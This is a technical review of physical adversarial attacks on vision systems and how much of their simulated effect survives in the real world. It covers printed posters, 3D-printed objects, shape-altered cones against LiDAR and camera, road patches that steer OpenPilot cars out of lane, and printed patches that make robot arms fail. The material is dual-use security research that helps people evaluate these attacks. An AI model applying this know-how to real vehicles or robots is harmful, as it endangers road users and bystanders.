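| YOLOv4 | 78.6% | 64% |
| YOLOv5 (used to make the poster) | 82.2% | 92% |
| YOLO11 | 84.4% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.9% | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN | 100% | 98% |
| DETR | 42.0% | 99% |

The average is 83% in the digital test and 90% in the physical one, but DETR accounts for the whole increase. Without DETR, the averages are 90% and 88%. Ma and colleagues do not explain DETR's result. The physical averages also depend on where the filming starts. YOLOv4 misread the poster in about 98% of frames within 15 metres but only 31% of those farther away, so starting farther away would have made the attack look weaker.

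Over all the camera angles, YOLOv5's rate for the stop-sign poster fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night, while its rate for a poster imitating a 5 km/h speed limit stayed above 96%. Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars past posters imitating a speed limit and a children-crossing sign, ten times per scenario, moving each car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. The difference from the 6.67% for hiding attacks is consistent with the memory explanation, though the attacks and the cars may also have differed in other ways.

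## Tests of 3D-printed objects

A full-colour 3D print comes from the same file as the simulated object, so nobody has to fit the pattern to a different shape. Athalye and colleagues made the first adversarial objects this way, a turtle and a baseball.

### The turtle and the baseball

The attack targeted InceptionV3, an image classifier. Athalye and colleagues picked the target classes at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They printed each object on a commercial full-colour printer and took 100 photographs of it, walking around it and moving it up and down. They also printed both objects in their ordinary colours, and the classifier recognised these versions in every photograph.

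| | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Simulated average, 200 patterns | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |

The turtle's 82% can't be compared directly with the simulated 83.4%, which is an average over ten digital objects, including a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target classes each and 100 rendered views per pattern. Those views also left out the lighting changes, printing errors and camera noise that the optimiser allowed for in the two printed patterns. Athalye and colleagues do not give a simulated success rate for either printed pattern, so the share of simulated success that carried over to the printed objects can't be calculated.

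For the printed objects, they made the pattern tolerate a wide range of errors instead of measuring the printer's colours. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they shifted the whole image by up to 0.15 and each colour channel by up to 0.15 more, on top of the multiplications described earlier. They also added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. Other conditions varied much less. The farthest simulated camera was only 20% farther away than the nearest, and the background was always one plain colour. They expect that a more accurate printer, or a better model of its colours, would have let them use a less visible pattern.

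The 23-point gap between the two objects is larger than chance would normally produce with 100 photographs of each. Athalye and colleagues do not explain the gap, but their simulated results suggest that printing need not be the cause. Success rates among the 200 simulated patterns had a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so two patterns picked at random would often differ by 20 points or more before printing.

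The target class probably matters too. When the classifier did not label the baseball "espresso", it often labeled it "coffee" or "bakery", which count as failures because they are not the target. If any wrong label counts as a success, the rates are 98% for the turtle and 90% for the baseball. An unlucky print could still explain part of the gap. Rendering both patterns from the camera positions in the photographs would show how much of the gap already existed in simulation.

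### Twenty prints and three renderers

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 20 printed objects in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*. Their method, TT3D, builds a 3D model of an object from a few pictures and uses a small neural network to colour its surface. The optimiser adjusts that network and slightly moves points on the surface. In simulation, an older method that recolours each point directly scored 99.9% against the classifier it attacked, but less than 9% against each of ten others. TT3D scored lower against the attacked classifier and much higher against the rest.

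The researchers designed ten of the printed objects to fool the classifier ResNet-101 and ten to fool DenseNet-121, and printed them on a Stratasys J850 Digital Anatomy printer. They placed each object on three different backgrounds and circled it with a phone for about 20 seconds, which gave 200 frames per background. The simulated test used 100 objects with 100 views each. In both tests, an attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the wrong label chosen for that attack.

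Huang and colleagues also rendered the finished objects in two programs that the optimiser had not used, Blender and MeshLab. The table compares all four results, with the physical results averaged over the three backgrounds.

| Classifier tested | Original renderer | Blender | MeshLab | Photographed prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, attacked directly | 89.0% | 83.9% | 60.7% | 83.1% |
| Ten others, same patterns | 65.4% | 47.9% | 48.7% | 51.6% |
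| DenseNet-121, attacked directly | 96.7% | 88.8% | 74.7% | 82.4% |
| Ten others, same patterns | 51.1% | 35.3% | 39.2% | 38.1% |

Against the two classifiers attacked directly, the success rate was 6 and 14 points lower for the prints than in the original renderer. Rendering the objects in MeshLab instead lowered it by 28 and 22 points. Against the other classifiers, the prints did about as well as renders from either program not used to design the pattern. Much of the apparent loss from printing may therefore come from the pattern's dependence on one renderer. Huang and colleagues report "no significant performance degradation" between renderers, but their own figures show a substantial drop. Rendering a pattern in a second program is a cheap test before paying for a print.

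One weakness of the comparison is that the simulated averages cover 100 objects and the physical ones only ten. Huang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the ten. If success varied between objects as much as it did for Athalye and colleagues, an average over ten could be off by about 13 points through chance. Taking 200 frames of each object doesn't solve this, because all 200 show the same print.

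The background also made a large difference to the results for the same prints. The optimiser had used only a white background. With the patterns made for ResNet-101, the related classifier ResNet-50 gave the target label in 42% of frames on one background and 85% on another. A physical test with a single background could therefore have given a misleading estimate of how well those patterns transferred to ResNet-50.

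### Printed vehicles and road obstacles

Unlike a printed baseball, a printed car is much smaller than the real object, so testing it raises the same problems as testing other scale models. In *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2022) printed a model jeep with a pattern meant to make detectors label it a person. They optimised the pattern against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then labels each one. The attack changes the labels of 300 proposed regions at once, because the detector would still find a vehicle if only one label changed.

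The simulated test used a city scene built in the game engine Unity, with 400 pictures of each pattern taken from all around the jeep, half in bright light and half in dim light. The camouflage lowered Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 from 1.00 to 0.06, while a random pattern lowered it only to 0.91. The camouflage also lowered AP@0.5 from 1.00 to 0.23 for YOLOv3 and to 0.49 for YOLOv5, neither of which was used in the optimisation.

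For the physical test, Duan and colleagues put the printed jeep on a turntable and filmed it with a phone. They report the results only as a graph of Faster R-CNN's average precision against distance, measured in vehicle lengths. Precision was low overall but rose with distance. Detectors usually do worse on distant objects, so the rise probably means that the adversarial pattern became less effective as the camera captured less of its detail. They don't describe testing a printed jeep without the pattern, so how much the physical attack lowered precision is unknown.

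For both the rendered and the printed jeep, the image regions that most influenced a classifier's "jeep" score were mainly the wheels, which carried no camouflage. The maps of these regions cover only a few views, but they suggest that the camouflage disrupted recognition of the body both in simulation and in the real world.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of a road obstacle, not its colour, to try to hide it from both a camera and a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. Paint barely affects a LiDAR, but a change of shape affects both sensors. Changing only the shape also avoids the need to print colours accurately, and a slightly dented traffic cone attracts less attention than a brightly patterned one.

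The optimiser moved each point on the object's surface by at most 2 cm along each axis, and a penalty for roughness made the result easier to print. Cao and colleagues then rendered the object 7 metres ahead of the car in 100 recorded road scenes, chosen so that all the unaltered objects were detectable in every scene. An attack succeeded only if both the camera model and the LiDAR model missed the object. Attacks using the cone and a bench succeeded in every scene, and those using a child's toy car succeeded in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the models.

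The first physical test used a full-size printed cube, 75 cm on each side, and a LiDAR mounted on a real car. The LiDAR detection model came from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. It missed the printed cube in 107 of 108 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 15 of 99, so the attack effect, measured as the difference in miss rates, was 84 percentage points. But the study gives no simulated result for the cube, and the box may have differed from it in material as well as shape.

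The team then lost access to the car, so they tested both sensors on a miniature road made of printed paper. They printed a clean cone and an adversarial one at 1:6.67 scale and placed each at the same 20 positions. The models missed the clean cone once and the adversarial cone 18 times. The attack effect was 85 points, compared with 100 in simulation, so the retained share was 85%. However, the optimiser had used this miniature road as the background for the printed cone, and all 20 positions lay within a 6 cm square where the models detected the clean cone best.

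The small scale also means that the cone may have escaped the LiDAR for some reason other than its optimised shape. A 2 cm dent becomes 3 mm on the small cone. The printer was accurate to 0.38 mm, so it could reproduce such a dent, but scanners of this type typically measure distance only to within about 3 cm, which is equivalent to 20 cm at full size. Some of that error shifts all the points together and leaves the measured shape intact, but the rest could easily hide a 3 mm dent. A printed cone with random dents would have tested whether the optimised shape mattered. In simulation, random dents of similar size succeeded in only 8% of scenes.

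More recent work on LiDAR has not produced a better pair of simulated and real-world results. *OBJVanish* (2025) reports 94.6% success against the detector PointRCNN in the CARLA simulator, but illustrates its real-world success with a different detector, SAFDNet.

### A printed plug with a useful control

The clearest recent results come from Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), who changed the shape of objects rather than their colour. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, they searched for small changes in shape that make a robot fail. Their software moves a few points on the object, bends the surrounding surface smoothly to follow, and runs the robot's task in a simulator. It keeps the shapes that cause the most failures and alters them again.

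Researchers printed two altered USB plugs in PLA, a common printing plastic, and had a robot arm try to insert each one 40 times. The test shows how well a printed shape can reproduce a simulated failure. It is not an attack on a vision model, because the network controlling the arm receives positions rather than camera images.

| Plug | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Retained share |
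|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 90% | – |
| Altered shape 1 | 25% | 22.5% | 95% |
| Altered shape 2 | 45% | 55% | 69% |

With 40 attempts per plug, the second retained share could be between about a third and 100%, so the difference between the two shapes may be due to chance.

Goel and colleagues then retrained the network in simulation on each altered shape and tried the same prints again. Success rose from 22.5% to 90% on the first shape and from 55% to 82.5% on the second. Since the arm could insert both plugs after retraining, rough edges or badly sized prints cannot explain most of the earlier failures. No study of printed colour patterns described here has a comparable control. One such control would be to retrain a classifier on renders of the adversarial turtle and then show it the printed turtle.

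The same researchers also printed an altered mustard bottle and screwdriver to test a network that plans grasps from 3D measurements of an object's surface. In 20 attempts each, the grasp success rate fell from 80% to 30% for the bottle and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver. Their tables include no simulated results for these two prints.

### Printing compared with wrapping

Printing avoids the refitting that the Peugeot needed, but it still involves some conversion. Before printing, Huang and colleagues had to turn the colours in their neural network into a flat image, with each part of the image assigned to a place on the object's surface.

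Colour accuracy remains the main weakness, and gloss is a separate problem. Athalye and colleagues' renderer calculates each pixel as a weighted sum of the pattern's colours plus a constant, and their lighting changes brighten or darken the whole image. A shiny print, by contrast, has small bright reflections that move with the camera and hide the pattern beneath them. Neither Athalye and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues describe the surface finish of their prints.

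Printer resolution matters less for small objects. InceptionV3 shrinks each picture to 299 pixels across, so if a photograph covers 50 cm, each pixel covers 1.7 mm. A printer accurate to 0.38 mm can produce finer detail than the classifier receives.

Size is a much stricter limit. Cao and colleagues avoided car-sized objects because they are hard to print and move, and even a cone one metre high would have needed an industrial printer. For a real car, only wrapping is practical. A wrapped car also keeps its own glass, tyres and metal, and the tester can try several patterns on it in turn and compare them with the same car unwrapped.

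Each new pattern requires printing a new object. Colours vary between prints, but the studies of colour patterns report no repeat prints of a design, so their results don't separate the effect of the pattern from the variation between prints. A tester who can afford six objects might learn more from printing one design three times, along with two clean copies and one with a random pattern, than from printing six different designs.

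A cheaper option is to wrap a paper print around a shape that unfolds flat, such as a cube or the side of a cylinder. The paper doesn't have to stretch, so the pattern fits about as well as it would on a 3D print. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, used these two shapes to draw a robot's gripper away from its goal, although they do not say how they made the objects. Averaged over the two shapes, the robot failed in 83% of simulated runs and 75% of real ones when the goal was a soup can, and in 84% and 62% when the goal was another cube. Each real average covers 60 runs, so only the second drop is clearly larger than chance would explain. Lee and colleagues blame lighting, shadows and print quality, but print quality alone would not explain why the drop was so much larger with the cube as the goal than with the soup can.

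## Tests in which a vehicle or robot acts on what it sees

A person drove the car in the billboard tests, so the model's steering errors never affected the car's path, and the tests didn't show whether the car would have left the road. In a closed-loop test, the victim model's output moves the machine, so the test can also show whether the machine recovers from a mistake, which can't be measured from photographs.

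### How a wrong frame becomes a failed run

Let $s_t$ be the position and speed of a car at frame $t$, and $o(s_t)$ the picture its camera takes from there. The victim model $f$ receives that picture with the attack $p$ in it and outputs a command $a_t$, which moves the car to its next state:

$$a_t = f\big(o(s_t) \oplus p\big), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\oplus$ means that the attack appears in the picture, and $T$ stands for the car's mechanics. A wrong command changes every later picture, and the model may then correct the error or add to it.

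Suppose that at each frame the model reduces the car's distance $d$ from the lane's centre by a tenth, while the attack pushes the car sideways by $b$. Then $d_{t+1} = 0.9\,d_t + b$. If the attack works in only one frame, the car moves by $b$ and is almost back in the centre 20 frames later. If it works in every frame, the distance approaches $10b$. If the edge of the lane is $9b$ from the centre, the car would leave the lane after 22 frames.

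Now suppose a printed pattern pushes the car 15% less than the simulated one. The distance can't exceed $8.5b$, so the car never leaves the lane and the attack retains none of its success, even though it kept 85% of its effect on each frame. If the edge were only $5b$ away, both versions would always succeed and the retained share would be 100%. Closed-loop results can therefore exaggerate a small loss or hide it.

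An attack on a single frame has very little effect on a real car's path. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied software that limits steering changes to 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Even if the attack produces a command to turn by 90°, the steering turns only 1.25° before the next frame arrives, which moves a car travelling at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 mm. But a sustained error grows very quickly, because the steering angle changes the car's heading and the heading changes its position. After one second of steering at the maximum rate, an ordinary car at that speed would move about 0.7 metres sideways.

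Robot arms also tolerate small errors. Many vision-language-action models represent each part of a movement as one of 256 evenly spaced values. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that switching to a neighbouring value has almost no physical effect. So an attack could change the model's output in every frame without stopping the arm from finishing its task.

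The run is therefore the unit to count. A lap of the model-car track described below takes about eight seconds, or 165 frames, but has only one outcome. The frames aren't independent trials, and those recorded after the car leaves the track mostly show how the network behaves in places it was never trained for.

A pass-or-fail count can still miss harm short of failure. In the simulated half of *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, one older attack made only 12.0% of runs fail on a set of long tasks, but it scored 73.3% on a second measure that also gives partial credit for delaying successful runs. Recording each run's completion time would reveal these delays.

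### A model car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared attacks on a 1:16 scale Donkey Car with the same attacks in its simulator. The real track was 11 metres long and 52 cm wide, with three right-hand curves and one left-hand curve. They built the simulated track from a high-resolution picture of the real one. They also matched the camera's height, field of view and frame rate, and used the same constant throttle.

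They tested three steering networks: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. For each environment, they drove 30 laps by hand and trained a separate copy of each network on the recordings, making six networks. Every copy then drove 50 laps in its own environment without leaving the track. Because the failure rate without an attack was zero in both environments, the attack's effect equals the failure rate under attack.

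The attack is a fixed image that software adds to the camera frames. An optimiser uses a network's training pictures to find a small change that turns its steering in a chosen direction. Stocco and colleagues made attacks for left and right, used each at normal and double strength, and applied them either throughout the lap or only near a curve. They ran 12 attacked laps per network in each environment.

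Stocco and colleagues counted a lap as failed if the car left the track, and distinguished cars that returned and completed the lap from cars that did not recover. They also gave each lap a severity score from 0 to 15, with higher scores for cars that did not recover and for failures early in the lap.

| Network | Failed in simulator | Did not recover | Failed on real track | Did not recover | Laps less severe in reality |
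|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 4 | 0 of 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 32 of 36 | 28 | 22 of 36 | 22 | 16 |

Overall, the attack kept 69% of its simulated effect in the real world, but the share varied widely among the three networks: 100% for DAVE-2, 83% for Epoch and zero for Chauffeur. No attacked lap was more severe in reality than in simulation.

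The DAVE-2 result is weak evidence of how well the simulator predicts reality. Every attacked lap scored 15 in both environments, which means the car left the track in the first of five sectors and did not recover. A weaker attack might have shown a difference. The result for Chauffeur could also exaggerate the loss, because a modest reduction in steering error may be enough to keep the car on the track in every lap. Stocco and colleagues do not report steering errors for the attacked laps, so the size of that reduction is unknown.

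Ordinary image corruptions, by contrast, caused slightly more failures in reality than in simulation. Stocco and colleagues added 19 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and noise, at five strengths. The cars failed in 206 of 285 laps in reality and 197 in simulation, though one driving model, Epoch, failed slightly less often in reality. The difference in severity was larger. The real car failed to recover in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation.

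This contrast helps narrow down why the attack was weaker on the real car. The motor, the wheels and the delay between a command and the car's response were the same for attacks and corruptions. If they reduced the effect of any disturbance to the images, the corruptions should also have caused less severe failures than in simulation. The cause is more likely to be in the images, the networks or the attack patterns.

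Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are harder to attack than simulated ones because they are noisier and more varied, but they did not test this. The networks and the attack images also differed between the two environments. The networks trained on real pictures may have been more robust, or the optimiser may have found weaker attack images for them. Training one network on pictures from both environments and using the same attack image in each would separate these possibilities.

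Comparing only the steering commands would also have been misleading. On clean laps, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and in the real world, but the real car made sharper turns and more frequent corrections than the simulated one. The real car had no position sensor, so Stocco and colleagues estimated where it was on the track from its camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm.

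### Can simulation replace the real test?

Stocco and colleagues conclude that simulation overestimates the number of failures an attack causes. Their totals support this, but Chauffeur accounts for eight of the ten extra failures in simulation. Chauffeur's 12 attacked laps in each environment also reuse the same left and right attacks at different strengths and times, so they provide much less evidence than 12 laps with unrelated attacks would.

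They also conclude that testers can reliably evaluate attacks in simulation alone. The two conclusions are compatible if testers use the simulator as a cautious filter, ignoring attacks that fail there and accepting that those that succeed may or may not work in reality. This is safe only if the simulator does not miss attacks that work on the real car. Only four attacked laps succeeded in the simulator, all with Chauffeur, and their real counterparts succeeded too. Four laps with one network are far too few to establish that the filter is safe.

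The simulator missed many real failures in the broader set of conditions, most of which were ordinary corruptions. Of 86 conditions that the simulated car handled without failing, 25 made the real car fail. Stocco and colleagues found a way to choose which of these conditions to test physically. They ran each simulated frame through the network many times with different parts switched off at random, and measured how much its steering varied. Testing only the half of them with the most variation would have found 21 of the 25 real failures.

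Neither conclusion applies directly to a printed pattern. The real-world half of the test used a real car and camera, but software added the attack after the camera had taken the picture, so printing, lighting and viewing angle could not weaken it. A printed version would probably lose more of its effect and might also be visible to the camera for only part of the lap.

### A dirty patch on the road

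The Dirty Road Patch attack targets lane-centring software, which steers a car while its driver supervises. The software detects the lane lines, plans a path between them and calculates the steering. Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot, an open-source system that runs on production cars. The patch looks like a dirty road repair. It uses only shades of grey, leaves the real lane lines in place and is darker than them.

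Once such a patch turns the car, the camera would record a different part of the road from the one in a prerecorded video. To optimise the patch on recorded video, Sato and colleagues therefore calculated the car's new position after each steering command and changed the perspective of the frames to match. The steering calculation has no usable gradient, so they had the optimiser bend the detected lane lines instead.

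The attack succeeds if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds, the assumed average reaction time of a driver. To leave its lane, the car has to move sideways 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the success rate was at least 97.5%, and the car left its lane after an average of no more than 0.903 seconds.

The researchers ran the driving software in a closed-loop simulator, where the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every attacked run. In the real-car trials, they injected recorded attack traces into the vehicle instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking enabled. They also tested the attack on a miniature road.

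The collision rate is 100% both in simulation and with the real car. The real-car trials show that the car and its emergency brakes do not prevent a crash once the attack affects the steering. They do not show that a camera on that car would misread a printed patch, so the equal rates don't mean that the patch kept its full effect. A miniature road can test printing and photography, but not how a full-size car responds.

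Testing these parts separately doesn't show how errors in early frames change the car's position, and therefore its view of the road, in later ones. The attack has to work for nearly a second, or about 18 frames in a row. If the printed patch works less well in the first few frames, the car will approach the rest of it from a different angle than the one used to optimise the patch. A low-speed drive over a full-size patch on a closed track would test the whole sequence.

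### Printed patches in front of robot arms

Most tests of patches against robot arms build on the attacks of Wang, Han and colleagues. One attack pushes each command as far as possible from the correct one, and another tries to produce the same attacker-chosen command in every frame. The group reports that the failure rate rose by 100% in simulation and 43% in the real world. The simulated figure is the largest effect they found, so the ratio between the two figures doesn't show how much of an attack's effect carries over to the real world.

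Three later studies placed printed patches in front of real robot arms. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, printed a patch from their simulated tests and used it against π0-FAST, a variant of the Pi0 model from the adversarial-sphere study. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* tested OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, with a patch on a stand facing the overhead camera. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed a universal patch, meant to work on models the attacker has never had access to.

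| Study and real task | Runs with patch | Failed without patch | Failed with patch | Failed with patch in simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, object handling | 200 | – | 42.5% | 24.75% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks*, bottle into pot | 50 | 28% | 88% | 80.7%, other tasks |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks*, toy tiger between bowls | 50 | 42% | 92% | 80.7%, other tasks |
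| Lu and colleagues, three tasks | 3 per task | – | 100% | – |

Li and colleagues tested the patch on the real arm only against π0-FAST, which failed more often there than in the simulator. They write that their real-world results are lower than the simulated ones, but for the patch this is true only in comparison with OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which failed in 100% and 54.65% of simulated runs and were not tested on the real arm.

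That does not show that printing made the patch stronger, because the failure rate includes runs that would have failed without the patch. Li and colleagues give no clean failure rate for the unmodified model on the real arm. A version they had retrained for another attack failed 40% of its clean runs on that arm. If the unmodified model failed equally often, the patch caused only 2.5 extra failures per hundred runs.

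The simulated effect is also uncertain. Han and colleagues found that π0-FAST failed 14.5% of clean runs on the same set of simulated tasks. By that figure, the patch raised the failure rate in simulation by about 10 percentage points. The share of this effect retained on the real arm would be 24% if the arm's clean failure rate was 40%, and 273% if it was 14.5%. We cannot determine the retained share from the 200 attacked runs without clean runs for comparison.

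The clean runs in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* provide much stronger evidence of a physical effect, because the differences in the table are too large to be due to chance. The physical tests had no harmless patch for comparison, but Lu and colleagues found in simulation that a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's average success only from 76.5% to 71.7%.

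The attacker needs to observe only the first part of a task, 40 frames by default, to make the patch. The optimiser adjusts the patch to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm in a fixed direction that would bend its path sharply. The attack was weakest on short tasks with tightly constrained movements. The study attributes this to the arm correcting small deviations before the task ended.

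The study does not report how often the model completes the simulated tasks without a patch, and its simulated runs may include only tasks that the model completes in that condition. Under the older attack, the model failed 12.0% of long tasks, but Han and colleagues found that OpenVLA fails 46.3% of such tasks with no patch, which suggests that the runs were filtered in this way. If so, the simulated average of 80.7% is best compared with the relative effects on the real arm, 83% and 86%, and the printed patch does not seem to have lost strength.

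That fits with a simulated check in which blurring or compressing the camera images lowered the patch's average success rate by less than two points, from 81.0%. The patch evidently doesn't depend much on fine detail, which is often the first thing lost in a photograph.

Lu and colleagues' universal patch made the real robot fail every time, including when they moved the patch to different places. They show photographs of successful clean runs but don't report how many clean runs they made. With only three runs per task, the result shows that the attack can work on a real robot but gives only a rough idea of how often it does.

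### "Physical" patches that stay in the simulator

Lu and colleagues also report much larger tests in two groups, labelled "Simulated" and "Physical", both run in LIBERO, a simulator for household tasks. In the "Simulated" group, the attacker made the patch on a model trained in simulation, and the victim model's success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. In the "Physical" group, the attacker made the patch on a model trained with footage of real robots, and the success rate fell only to 40.25%. For every set of tasks, the two groups have identical success rates without a patch, which is consistent with both using the same patch-free tests.

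Han and colleagues use the label in the same way. Their own attack, DURA, made 79.3% of runs fail in the "Physical" group and 86.0% in the "Simulated" group when it had access only to the victim model's actions. None of the difference comes from printing, real light or a real arm.

Lu and colleagues suggest that their "Physical" results are weaker because real scenes are more cluttered and varied, and because a real robot's motion smoothing and mechanical redundancy partly compensate for wrong commands. Motion smoothing on a real robot cannot have affected these results, because the tests did not use one. The training footage could have affected them, but the model used to make the patch changed along with it, and Lu and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

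Smoothing might still protect a real arm from some attacks. Suppose the controller combines 80% of its previous output with 20% of the model's latest command. If one command is wrong, only a fifth of its error reaches the output at that step. But if a patch causes the same wrong command ten times in a row, the output contains 89% of the error. Smoothing should therefore help most against attacks whose errors keep changing direction, and much less against a patch that always causes an error in the same direction. None of these studies ran the same attack with and without smoothing, though this would be a simple test both in simulation and on a real arm.

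Han and colleagues ran a small demonstration on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in view, continued when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. Adding and removing the patch within a run is useful because the lighting, camera and objects stay the same. The demonstration would have been more informative if they had also shown the arm a harmless card of the same size.

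## How to find which condition caused the loss

Too many conditions changed at once between the simulated car and the wrapped Peugeot to tell which of them weakened the attack. To find the cause, a tester has to run intermediate tests between the simulator and the street, changing as little as possible from one to the next.

### A test in stages

The stages below assume that the tester starts with a laboratory scene and builds a 3D model of it.

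| Stage | What changes from the stage before |
|---|---|
| Pattern pasted into a picture of the scene | – |
| Pattern rendered in a 3D model of the scene | How the pattern tilts, shrinks and passes behind other objects |
| Pattern on a screen in the real scene | The real camera and object replace the 3D model and its errors |
| Printed pattern in the same place | Ink and paper, and a surface that reflects light instead of emitting it |
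| The same print outdoors | Sunlight, weather, background and camera movement |

Let $e$ be the attack effect at each stage, measured against a clean baseline from that same stage. The total loss is the sum of the losses at the four steps:

$$e_{\text{paste}} - e_{\text{outdoor}} = (e_{\text{paste}}-e_{\text{render}}) + (e_{\text{render}}-e_{\text{screen}}) + (e_{\text{screen}}-e_{\text{print}}) + (e_{\text{print}}-e_{\text{outdoor}})$$

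Suppose the effects in successive tests are 80, 70, 66, 60 and 35 points. The attack lost 45 points in total, 25 of them when the print was moved outdoors, so the tester should check the outdoor conditions before attributing the loss to the printer.

Most steps still combine several changes, which the tester can test separately. Rendering the pattern in the colours of a scanned print isolates the effect of the colour error and needs no new photographs. Photographing the outdoor print in shade and then in sun, from the same tripod position, isolates the effect of light. For a robot, running the same attack with motion smoothing on and off separates the controller's effect from the camera's.

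Matching the poses rules out viewpoint as a cause of the loss and reduces the number of photographs the test needs. With two separate sets of 300 pictures and success rates near 50%, chance can shift the difference by about 8 points. If both stages use the same 300 poses, and 30 poses change from success to failure while 12 change the other way, the loss is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

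The camera has to stay the same too. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that work through one automotive camera's lens or image-processing software but not through another's, even with the same classifier. These attacks reached their target label more than 90% of the time. A tester who photographs the screen with a phone and the outdoor print with a dashboard camera could mistake the camera's effect for the sunlight's.

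The loss measured at each step can depend on which conditions have already changed. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) imitated printing errors by adding random colour changes of up to 20% to digital patches. The success rate fell from 89.4% to 83.3% for an ordinary patch, and from 74.2% to 27.3% for a patch restricted to about a quarter of full brightness. The colour errors alone lowered the success rate by 6 points and the brightness limit alone lowered it by 15, but together they lowered it by 62. A tester would therefore attribute 6 points of the loss to the colour errors if they were introduced before the brightness limit, but 47 points if they were introduced after it.

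Testing a suspected cause both by adding it alone to the simulation and by removing it alone from the final physical test is therefore useful. If the two results differ a lot, the cause produces most of its loss in combination with something else.

### Seven real scenes rebuilt in 3D

Yuan and Zhang compared three of these stages: a pasted pattern, a rendered pattern and a printed pattern. Three of their seven scenes showed a road sign, and the other four showed a desk item, such as a binder. Each scene had about 305 images. They attacked a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, and counted the attack as successful only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

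They rebuilt each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of soft, semi-transparent blobs. Software adjusts each blob's position, size, colour and opacity until pictures of the blobs match the photographs. It can then render the scene from camera positions where no photograph was taken.

Adding the patch was harder, because it was optimised for one view and there was no picture of it from any other. The software recoloured the blobs on the object's surface and added a dense layer of new ones on a plane fitted to that surface. It adjusted both until the render from that view matched the attacked picture. In other views, it penalised any change outside the area where the patch should appear. Without those constraints, the software could have matched the picture with a layer floating in front of the object, which would have drifted off the surface as the camera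 moved.

The pasted version is a render of the clean scene with the flat patch warped to fit each camera position and laid on top. It has the same patch, background and pose as the rebuilt version, so the two differ only in how the patch is added to the image. The table gives the success rates.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs of the print | Rebuilt scene | Pasted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
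| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

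The clearest result is for close, steep views, where the pattern succeeded in 59.85% of images when pasted and in none when placed in the rebuilt scene. Only the way the patch was added to the picture had changed, so pasting caused the error. Results from the photographs agree with those from the rebuilt scene. *Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems* (Nder and Hedna, 2025) also reports a large difference between pasting and rendering, in a simulated cargo trailer. Patches optimised in a 3D render made a classifier label an empty trailer as full 84.94% of the time, compared with 26.51% for patches optimised by pasting.

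Going from the rebuilt scene to the photographs adds ink, paper and a real camera, and removes any errors in the reconstruction. Within 3 metres, these changes together moved the success rate by at most 5.3 points in any row. Beyond 3 metres, the printed patch did much worse than the rendered one in both rows. The ink and paper were the same at every distance, so they cannot by themselves explain a gap that appears only beyond 3 metres. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and the estimated pose matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. They did not test this, but one way to do so would be to put more pixels on the object with a longer lens, in both the photographs and the renders. If the success rates then agreed again at 4 metres, the shortage of pixels would be the likely cause.

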